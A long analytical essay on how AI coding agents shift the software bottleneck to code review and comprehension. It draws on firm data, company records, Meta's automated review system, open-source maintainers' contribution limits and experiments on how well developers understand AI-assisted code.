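Before a firm adopted agents, its pull requests took an average of 3.56 days from submission to approval. Twelve months after adoption, they took 56.1% longer, or about two extra days. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, and the time from the start of review to the merge grew by 58.5%. Pull requests also drew 38.6% more comments. The researchers suspect that agent-written code is lower in quality and needs more correction, and conclude that code review has become the bottleneck.

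Their model also implies that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. According to 山下, engineers spend only 30% to 40% of their time writing code. If the figure was 35% and all the freed hours went into review, review grew from about 18% of working time to 26%, almost as much as the 27% left for coding.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, even though each developer submitted over a third more pull requests. Before reading the paper, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to much more code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew that claim and now thinks the gap between code and finished work exists because reviewers catch faults and send changes back, which would make the bottleneck a working safeguard.

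He cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a bug report in Jira is very different from an outage.

Human reviewers also may not be working much harder on each change. AI tools wrote 23.3% of the review comments at these firms. If the 38.6% rise in comments includes those, and there were hardly any before, people are writing only about 6% more comments per pull request (1.386 × 0.767 = 1.06). The labour estimates give a similar result, since review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, or about 6% more labour for each pull request. Most of the extra days may then be time when nobody is looking at the code.

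Data on who reviews code bear on the strong form of the claim, that understanding is the real limit. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer had worked on the same body of code before. Woodruff concludes that a firm cannot clear its review queue simply by hiring, because its review capacity depends on how many people already understand each part of the system.

This is plausible, and it fits what developers at Microsoft said in 2013 about unfamiliar files. But the figure reflects a custom, since teams usually ask a teammate to review, and teammates have usually worked on the same code. Showing that familiarity limits output would require giving similar changes to reviewers who are familiar with the code and reviewers who aren't, then comparing the speed and quality of their reviews. Having worked on code before is also weak evidence of understanding it. A developer who once corrected a spelling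 mistake in the shop's checkout might count as having worked on it without having any idea how delivery charges work.

### Does the queue explain the gap?

As in the earlier queueing example, a longer wait does not by itself reduce the number of changes that get finished. If every pull request at these firms eventually got through, about 2.1 times as many would be open at any moment (1.357 × 1.561), but resolved issues would still rise in step with pull requests, and they actually rose by far less.

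Review could hold output down by making each resolved issue take more attempts. The estimates imply about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue (1.357/1.137). Reviewers may have rejected more changes, more changes may have needed follow-up repairs, or developers may have split the same work into smaller pieces. Splitting remains possible even though each pull request contained about 6% more code, because agents tend to use more lines for the same job.

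The time review takes from other work is better evidence of a bottleneck. If engineers moved more than a fifth of their coding labour to review, they wrote less code than they could have, and it would be odd for firms to allow that unless review were holding them back. But the labour figures are estimates from a model designed to allow for a review bottleneck, not hours recorded on timesheets.

Neither study tried giving some teams more review capacity, which would be the direct test. Jellyfish describes a small trial at its own offices in which 18 engineers got an AI reviewer and their throughput of pull requests more than doubled. Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring such things, says the engineers shipped code differently rather than writing more of it. If they split the same amount of code into more, smaller pull requests, the doubling is little evidence that they finished more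 work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has a longer record of a review queue, but only from one firm, which ordered its developers to double their output.

### Other explanations

Several other causes could produce the same gap between code and finished software. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls knowledge work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI compresses only the middle layer. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* argues that delays in software always came from product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, legal compliance and release procedures. In MIT Sloan's article on the research, Demirer also cites later stages that wait for people to make decisions.

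If deciding what to build were the only limit, engineers with agents would run out of agreed work, the list of open issues would shrink, and reviewers would have spare time. In Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests rose and then waited longer, so people at these firms had evidently found plenty to work on. But engineers can be busy even when good decisions are scarce, because they can fill the time with less important changes, which join the same queue. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary draft of the paper, mentions that many companies use AI for bug backlogs and maintenance because mistakes there are less risky. Each such repair adds as much to a count of resolved issues as the shop's discount rule does.

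Integration and release are harder to separate from review. O'Reilly cites data on 28 million automated build-and-test runs from CircleCI, a company that provides them. Activity was heavy on feature branches, the separate copies where developers work on changes, while throughput on the main shared code was flat or falling. Changes are therefore being held up somewhere between being written and being merged. Human review happens at that stage, but slow automated tests and conflicts between different people's changes to the same file can also cause delays there. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks and singled out the automated build system.

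Chen and Stratton can separate out part of the gap, because they measure how long code waits for a reviewer. But they count an issue as resolved only after the code goes live, so the gap also includes delays after approval, which the 56.1% rise leaves out. The GitHub study counts pull requests opened and releases, but doesn't measure the wait between them.

Weak demand for new software fits the app store data well, but it fits the firm data less well because a Jira issue is work that somebody in the company has already asked for. If nobody wanted the extra software, firms would have little reason to start it, let alone to move engineers into reviewing it. Weak demand could still slow review indirectly, since a reviewer may leave a change for a few days when no customer is waiting for it. The firm data would then show a longer queue, just as they would if there were too few reviewers.

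Extra code can be useful even when it doesn't finish more issues. An agent might tidy the whole checkout while adding the discount, which makes a large diff but only one finished issue. The Jellyfish article says engineers may use the time they save to add tests or clean up old code, gains that a count of features would miss. Some of that work makes future changes easier, so its benefit may take more than 12 months to appear. Useful work and padding both add lines of code, and neither study measures how much an issue or a release was worth to its users.

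Selection is a greater danger in the GitHub study, because the developers chose when to adopt an agent. A developer may adopt one on the day they begin a new project, then write a lot of code for months and publish nothing until much later. This would produce large apparent effects on lines and small ones on releases even if the agent made no difference. The placebo products are a partial check on this. Their effects also shrink somewhat from lines to releases, but are much smaller at every stage. The flat trends before adoption help less, since a new project has no earlier trend.

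At the firms, selection could instead arise if a company bought agents around the time it hired engineers or started a large product, though the long approval process makes such close timing less likely. That delay doesn't rule out selection into the sample. A firm that already pays to measure its engineering is probably more likely than others to notice a growing queue and assign people to it.

The firm data are reasonable evidence that review is one of the limits at established companies with teams of engineers. The GitHub data show a broader human limit, mostly in the work the author does before review begins. These data come from public projects, which are often run by one person, and don't cover software that companies write for their own use. The flat use of new apps suggests there is also a limit among the people the software is for.

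### What faster review would change

Chen and Stratton use their model to simulate software output to 2031. If review stays at its present pace, output ends up 57.8% higher than before AI and levels off there. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

This calculation shows what would follow if the model were right, so it isn't evidence that review is the bottleneck. If a model assumes that every change needs human review, the speed of review will limit its output, as any weak link would.

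The output figures also understate the difference between the two scenarios. The model assumes limited demand for software, so firms use part of the productivity gain to employ fewer engineers. Employment falls by 10.3% with review at its present pace and by 76.2% with fast review. Output per engineer is therefore about 1.8 times the old level in the slow case (1.578/0.897) and 18.5 times in the fast one (4.414/0.238). So far the firm data show no significant change in engineering employment.

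Woodruff worries about how a finance director will respond to the 341.4% figure. Smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a diff would make review faster. So would letting more changes through automatically or setting managers a target for time to merge. A dashboard would show time to approval falling in both cases, and the firm may not discover for months whether anyone still understood the changes.

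## What happens to human review when the volume of code rises?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers a target of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it put no limit on spending on AI tools. By the tenth month, output had roughly doubled. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses the company's records to show how output rose and what happened to code review.

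The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did, but followed individual developers rather than firms. They compared developers who started using AI with colleagues whose AI use had not changed over the same months. Developers started at different times, which makes the design "staggered", and the tools' logs gave the dates. A simple before-and-after comparison around June 2025 would have mixed the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed at the company at that time. Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't would also have been misleading, because early adopters had been submitting far more pull requests all along.

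Suppose a developer who starts using AI in September goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% rise, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 22, a 10% rise. The estimated effect of AI is then about 18% (1.30/1.10). If everyone had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, both groups would show the increase and it would cancel out. It would not cancel out if developers began splitting their work in the same month they adopted AI, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

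By this method, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level with heavier use. The effects are smaller and less certain when adopters are compared only with people who had not yet adopted. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike, and the design cannot show how much of that AI caused. Reviewers received the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

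### Who reviewed the extra code

The review figures are simple counts over time. AI reviewers arrived for the whole company at once, which left no comparison group.

Because the company also had more developers, total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without commenting stayed at about half.

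Shares of a fast-growing total are easy to misread. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, which divide up roughly like this:

| Human review | Of 100 at the start | Of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Only 26 of the 210 extra pull requests got a comment from a human reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Nine times as many pull requests got no human review.

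A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the code carefully. By the end, an AI reviewer had usually commented too, and may already have made the small points about style and forgotten cases that filled human reviews at Microsoft in 2013, so a person could read the whole diff and have nothing to add. The records don't include reading time, so they can't show whether a silent reviewer read the diff or clicked "approve" without looking.

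### What reverts miss

The company's measures of quality barely changed. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

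A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and removes that change instead of repairing it. At the online shop, a customer with a $102 basket pays $1.80 more than before the discount and probably never complains. If an employee did spot the problem, the shop would correct the delivery rule instead of reverting the discount. Code that slowly becomes tangled, or that nobody at the company can explain, doesn't lead to reverts either. Thin review could even keep the number of reverts down, because fewer people would know the code well enough to notice faults.

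A less reassuring figure from the same company is that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may finally have had time to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no issue-tracker data.

### Review at larger companies

Meta has seen a similar increase in code. The growth figures that Houck cites come from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Each developer made 51% more changes, with about twice as much code in each, which would mean about 3.1 times as much code per developer (1.51 × 2.06). Agents account for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

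Meta responded with RADAR, a system that estimates each change's risk, has an AI reviewer read the change, and merges the safest ones without waiting for a person. It has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged 331,000. Engineers later reverted changes that went through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so we would expect low rates even if its review added nothing.

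Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible if taken literally. Houck reads it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. He also notes the RADAR team's warning that people may learn less from one another as automated review expands.

Company records show approvals and waiting times but little of what reviewing is like. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company. They then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. The survey also asked people who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding how often they met particular problems now:

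| Problem | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row stands out because more people said they now spend extra time on poorly explained changes (42%) than said they spend less (25%), even though written descriptions have improved, presumably because agents write them. A good description doesn't help much if the reviewer asks why the code works this way and the author doesn't know. One interviewee used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly, but now reviews every pull request as carefully as an intern's, because the colleague may never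 have looked at the code.

Most respondents (71%) said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had already dealt with the small faults, but others no longer had time to review code line by line. Both kinds of reviewer would leave fewer comments, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting the approvals without comments at the company with the doubling target.

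AI review was almost universal at the multinational, and 78% of those who had used it said it improved the quality of their reviews. But people who used it did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of code. If anything, they found it slightly harder, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use AI review.

The remedies that survey respondents preferred suggest that reviewers need the author's knowledge more than they need extra readers or time. Among respondents who had seen each remedy in use, roughly 72% put "more context on the author's intent" among their two most helpful, and 66% chose having authors review their own work first. Only about 35% chose assigning more people or hours to review. However, this was an opinion poll with a 9% response rate, and nobody measured whether any of the remedies sped up review. Respondents were also divided on whether review had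 become a worse way to keep up with the codebase, with 43% saying it had and 38% disagreeing.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, a result that favors CodeRabbit's commercial interests. Review had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a system merges it automatically, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

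### Strangers' pull requests

A company pays for both the writing and the reviewing of its code. In open source, anyone can propose a change, and an agent can prepare the pull request in minutes. The project's maintainers, who are often unpaid, then have to work out whether it is correct, whether the project wants it, and who will look after it later. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves to the reviewer.

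People may send such changes to improve their CVs, even when they don't use the software. Neil (2026), a maintainer, points out in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that GitHub displays a person's contributions and that recruiters look at them. Someone can now ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes, then put these contributions on a CV whether or not they were worth the maintainers' time.

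Maintainers have begun to ration review time, and some limit who can submit code and how much. GitHub now lets a project turn pull requests off, restrict them to approved collaborators or cap the number that an outsider can have open. Moraes and Wolf (2026), in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, present the limits as a way to manage volume. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) gives examples of stricter rules. tldraw and Flue automatically close pull requests from outsiders and ask for a written proposal instead. Ghostty asks contributors to get an idea accepted by maintainers before sending code. The browser project Ladybird takes no outside pull requests, although its policy doesn't show that AI was the only reason.

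Other projects have stopped paying for contributions. The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying people who report security flaws, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). ESLint, which checks code for mistakes, ended its paid contributor programme, according to *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026).

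Outright bans on AI-written contributions are less common than the publicity about them suggests. The online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with such bans in November 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, 2026) examined the AI policies of popular projects and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Almost half require contributors to disclose it. Common defences include closing weak pull requests quickly, banning the people who send them and refusing fully autonomous agents.

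*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes maintainers who use AI extensively but reject all outside code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This is good evidence that understanding is scarcer than code. Maintainers who like a stranger's idea can have their own agent write the code, and will then know what they asked for and why. Using the stranger's version saves them little work, and they have to figure out what it was meant to do.

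Rationing also has drawbacks. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below its expected level. Some of these contributors may later become maintainers, so a project that shuts outsiders out could eventually run short of people who understand its code. Limits on volume also don't determine whom to trust. Chiang points out that the xz backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool, came from an account that the project already trusted.

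### Why agents' pull requests can merge faster

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* summarises earlier studies of public projects, which found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, although maintainers accept fewer of them. If review is so overloaded, agents' pull requests ought to wait longer.

The choice of tasks could produce this result by itself. Suppose a documentation change takes 2 hours to merge and a new feature takes 40, whoever wrote it. If 70% of agents' changes are documentation and 30% are features, their average is 13.4 hours. If people have the opposite mix, their average is 28.6 hours. Suppose slower review then makes agents' changes of both kinds take 25% longer to merge. The agents' average rises to 16.8 hours, which is still well below people's, even though each kind of change takes longer when an agent wrote it.

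Real task mixes differ less than this, but in the same direction. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents' pull requests contained relatively more documentation and tests than people's, and less work on build systems and routine upkeep. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh found in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) that developers give agents mostly repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that maintainers are more likely to merge narrow, clearly defined changes.

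Many merges also involve no visible discussion. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 79.1% showed no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. A person visibly stepped in on only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex, but on 29 of the 49 from GitHub's Copilot. A developer may check Codex's work inside the tool, then open a pull request and merge it a minute later because nobody else has to look at it. Codex also supplied most of the agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied (6,057 of 9,428). Maintainers merged 90% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 38% of those from another agent, Devin.

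Average merge times leave out rejected changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that in five projects, maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. If the rejected changes were the hard ones, the agents' average covers mostly easy ones. However, part of the gap in merge rates reflects who has permission to merge. People often merged their own changes without anyone else's approval, but few of the agents' changes were merged that way. Once a third party had approved a change, the merge rates were almost identical, at 95% and 96%.

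Closer comparisons reverse the result. At the company with the doubling target, the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took 22% longer from first commit to merge. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. Together these results suggest that many agent pull requests go through almost untouched, while the rest take more effort than a person's.

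Much of the public data dates from 2025, so it misses part of the drop in unreviewed agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues found.

### Slower and more thorough, or thinner?

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, approval took longer and reviewers left more comments per pull request after the firms began using agents, which may mean they were taking more care. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, reviewers commented on a shrinking share of changes.

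Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Behaviour may differ from these answers. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers, in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it. The developers accepted more incorrect code when it was complex, which is a bad sign if pull requests are growing.

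Review can also become both slower and less thorough at the same company. At the company with the doubling target, the 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. For those that got a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell mainly because fewer changes got written human comments. A study of the company in late 2025 would therefore have found a growing queue, much like the one Chen and Stratton found, even though a few months later more changes were bypassing the slower form of review.

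Whether overload leads to longer waits or thinner review therefore probably depends on what a company allows. If every change needs a person's considered approval, changes wait. If AI review or automatic approval is enough for some of them, the wait shrinks and so does the amount of human review. Both happened at Meta, where fewer changes were reviewed within a day and hundreds of thousands bypassed the review queue. The size of the increase may also matter, since reviewers can handle a third more pull requests but hardly three times as many. A public target for merged pull requests also gives everybody a reason to approve them.

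Comment counts are a poor measure of how carefully people review code. Chen and Stratton's figure includes comments by AI tools. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. An instruction such as "Fix the failing test" counts as a comment but doesn't show that anyone studied the code.

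Averages can also hide a split among reviewers. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports hearing that some developers now approve any change on which the AI reviewer has no real comments, while colleagues who still read the code carefully feel overwhelmed. Suppose ten pull requests used to get two human comments each, and now five get none while the other five get five each. The average has risen by 25%, even though half the pull requests get no human comments.

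Something like this seems to have happened at the company with the doubling target. After June 2025, the average number of human comments per pull request rose by roughly 40% or more, the researchers estimate, while the share of pull requests with a commented review fell by almost half. Some of the extra comments may be instructions to agents. If the same two changes occurred at Chen and Stratton's firms, review would look more thorough unless someone also counted the pull requests on which no person had commented.

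## What does understanding unfamiliar code require, and does delegating the writing weaken it?

Reviewers at the multinational company wanted to know what the author had meant more than they wanted extra colleagues to read the code. The online shop's four-line diff shows that someone can follow every line of a change and still not understand it.

The reader first guesses what the code is for. The description mentions a discount, and names such as `subtotal` and `delivery` suggest that these lines add up an order. The reader then traces values through the lines and works out which lines run in which cases. Careful tracing is enough to find the first fault, the missing discount on a basket of exactly $100, without knowing the rest of the shop's code.

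The reader has to connect the change to the rest of the system to find the other fault, the unexpected delivery charge. The last line passes the reduced subtotal to `delivery`, which is defined in another file. A developer who knows the checkout may remember at once that free delivery starts at $95. A newcomer has to suspect that the delivery charge depends on the subtotal, find the file and read it. A larger change may call dozens of such functions, most of them harmless.

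### How long it takes

Comprehension took up the largest share of developers' time well before coding agents. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites a 2018 field study of professional developers by Xia and colleagues that put the share at about 58%. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. 82% said they now spent less time writing code, and their attention had moved from creating code to verifying it. These are the engineers' impressions, not logged hours, but they give no reason to think that the share of time spent on comprehension has fallen.

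Fagan's inspection rates from the 1970s, such as 125 lines an hour for studying systems code, give a rough idea of how fast people can read code closely. In threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (2026), a developer describes a feature that seemed simple but came to 50,000 lines of AI-generated code. At Fagan's rates, one person would need 400 hours to study it if it were systems code, or between 67 and 100 hours if it were business code. People can read faster than this, and much of the code may be repetitive, but someone reading at ten times Fagan's rate for systems code would still need a 40-hour week.

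AI can both write and explain code, but *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no sign in its experiment that this speeds up reading. People with an AI assistant answered questions about a piece of code no more accurately than people without one. They also reacted 11.2% more slowly to a separate signal while they worked, which indicates a heavier mental load, although their own ratings of the effort didn't show it. The researchers rightly call this only an absence of evidence for a benefit, since the assistant might help with harder code than they tested.

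### Naur's theory of the program

The computer scientist Peter Naur offered an explanation of why reading the text may not be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" in their own heads, and that the program and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration but also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases.

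A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to fit in a new requirement. Suppose the shop's developers must decide whether free delivery should depend on the price before or after the discount. The answer depends on why the shop set the $95 limit, and the code contains only the number. If the aim was to encourage larger orders, the price before the discount makes more sense, but if the shop needs $95 of revenue to cover the courier's bill, it should use the price after the discount.

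Better documentation could record that reason, but Naur thought documents could never record everything, because changing a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He compared this to recognising a face or a tune, which people can do without being able to list their criteria.

His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full code and long written discussions of the design, and could ask group A for advice. But in several major cases, group B proposed changes that made no use of features the documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers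 later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

This is a harsh verdict on any team that inherits working code. If everyone who built the shop's checkout leaves, the program is dead in Naur's terms, even though it still takes orders. This becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team could still add the discount in any of several ways that all produce the right prices. But the team could not tell which ways fit the original design and which were patches, so the code would slowly decay as the compiler did.

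Naur also held that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. In an essay on the paper, Jimmy Miller points out that even people who like Naur's view tend to reject this part. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who agreed that programming is theory building but called the claim of impossibility "unproved" and put his hopes in better documentation methods.

Knuth's position seems more reasonable. Group B's failures show that good documents don't guarantee understanding, but they don't show what the group could have worked out with another year of study. Naur also limited his conclusion to "certain kinds of large programs", and he had only a couple of cases. These objections don't undermine the weaker claim that a new team has to spend a lot of time rebuilding the theory and may never recover some of the original reasons.

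The company with the doubling target, whose code ranges from a core first written in 2012 to services only a few years old, provides some field evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the gains from AI were concentrated in the newer repositories (separate bodies of code) and barely present in the legacy ones. This may be because fewer people still understood the old code, so writing it faster helped little. But old code can also have poor tests or a structure that agents handle badly, and the company's records are not enough to separate these causes.

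When an agent writes the code, a team may lack the theory from the start, rather than losing it as the people who wrote the code leave. The team has the theory only if the developer who instructed the agent picked it up along the way.

### Does writing code force people to understand it?

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues that developers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) calls this a built-in "control gate". That gate is missing when an agent's change has already passed the automated tests, because a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand the change can approve it.

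Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. In studies of the "illusion of explanatory depth", for instance, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. He adds that a language model produces code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated recommendations too readily. (Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" is the classic source for related worries about people who supervise machines.)

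Writing code by hand ensures less understanding than this argument implies. Developers have long copied solutions from websites without understanding them. Even those who write their own code need to understand only enough to make the change work. The shop's developer could write the discount by hand, see both tests pass and never open the file with the delivery charge. People may also judge their understanding of code better than their understanding of sewing machines, which several experiments have now tested.

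### What authors know about code they didn't write

Oertel and colleagues compared how well people found faults in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with a chatbot, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot's help, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece of code, including a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. Until then, the participants hadn't known that the study was about comprehension.

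| Code | Faults found | Adjusted time per fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

So people understood chatbot-assisted code less well than code they wrote by hand, but much better than a stranger's. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming on average, while searching the resulting code for faults took half a minute longer. Part of the difference in understanding between hand-written and chatbot-assisted code may be memory rather than comprehension, because participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in hand-written code and 34.3% in chatbot-assisted code.

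A colleague who reviews a pull request is usually in the third row, whoever wrote the code. Delegating the writing doesn't make that colleague any less familiar with the code, but it moves the author from the first row to the second, or close to the third if the author barely read it. The author then has less to tell a reviewer who asks why the code works that way.

These participants' ratings of their own understanding were somewhat accurate, since those who rated it higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings scored their understanding of the hand-written and chatbot-assisted code equally, so many either missed a difference or had none. Ten said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." This is the missing gate that Spinellis describes, although this participant seems to have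 been fully aware of it.

Longer tasks gave a similar result. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), gave 69 people two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each. About two-thirds were students, and the rest were researchers and professional developers. Participants could use any AI tool for one task and none for the other. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the participant's own code, such as where the code checks that a number is in the valid range. Participants could look at their code while answering but could not use AI.

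The median participant completed 84 of the task's 100 points with AI and 35 without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI, down from 100% without it. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated the drop at about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11.

The average covers tasks with very different results. One group of master's students had to write a set of automated tests from scratch, and AI helped this group the most. Their average completeness was 90 with AI and 46 without, but the average share of correct answers was 55% with AI and 93% without. Among bachelor's students, the shares were 82% with AI and 85% without. Understanding may therefore suffer most where agents are most useful, though only 12 students did the test-writing task, and each did it only once, either with or without AI.

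People can answer a lower percentage of questions correctly and still understand more software in total. If completeness stands for the amount of working software, the median participant with AI understood about 73 points' worth (87.5% of 84), compared with 35 for the median participant without AI. They also had about 10 points' worth that they could not explain, compared with none. This arithmetic on medians is crude, but it shows that AI can increase both the amount of software people understand and the amount they don't. How much the unexplained software matters depends on what it contains.

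Both experiments let people use chatbots, which leave users to put much of the code together themselves. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a coding agent that edits files directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe. Half used the agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their code without being able to see it in full, and had 20 minutes to add new features with help only from the chatbot.

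Agent users built better first versions in less time than chatbot users but did much worse on the questions, a gap that is large by statistical convention. They did only slightly better at adding features, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. The agent had given them better code to start from, but they understood it less well. They recognised this and still preferred the agent.

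Closer review of the agent's work was also associated with better understanding. Students who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt. The more careful reviewers had more background knowledge, so the reviewing may not explain the whole difference. Even they scored below the average for students who had written most of the code themselves.

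However, writing code by hand doesn't always produce a better understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants added to existing code with and without GitHub Copilot. They completed more of the task with Copilot, but there was no sign of a difference in how well they understood the code. One participant with Copilot passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The study had only 15 participants, according to Oertel and colleagues, so it could have missed a modest difference. The result fits the objection to Spinellis that people can make a change work while learning little about the code around it.

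Delegation may also weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI.

### Learning something new

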